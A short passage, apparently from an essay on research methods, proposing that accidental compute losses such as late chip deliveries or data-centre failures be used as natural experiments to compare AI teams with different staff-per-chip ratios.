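Better records reduce guesswork, but companies would still have chosen the inputs themselves. Records of accidents could help with that, because when a chip delivery arrives months late or a data centre fails, some teams lose compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. A company that logged each team's staff, chips and results every week could compare how the loss affected teams with many and few people per chip. Baruffaldi and Gaessler's data on damaged laboratories might allow a rough version of this comparison. Such a comparison would be weaker evidence than a lottery, because the heavily staffed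 teams may also do a different kind of research.
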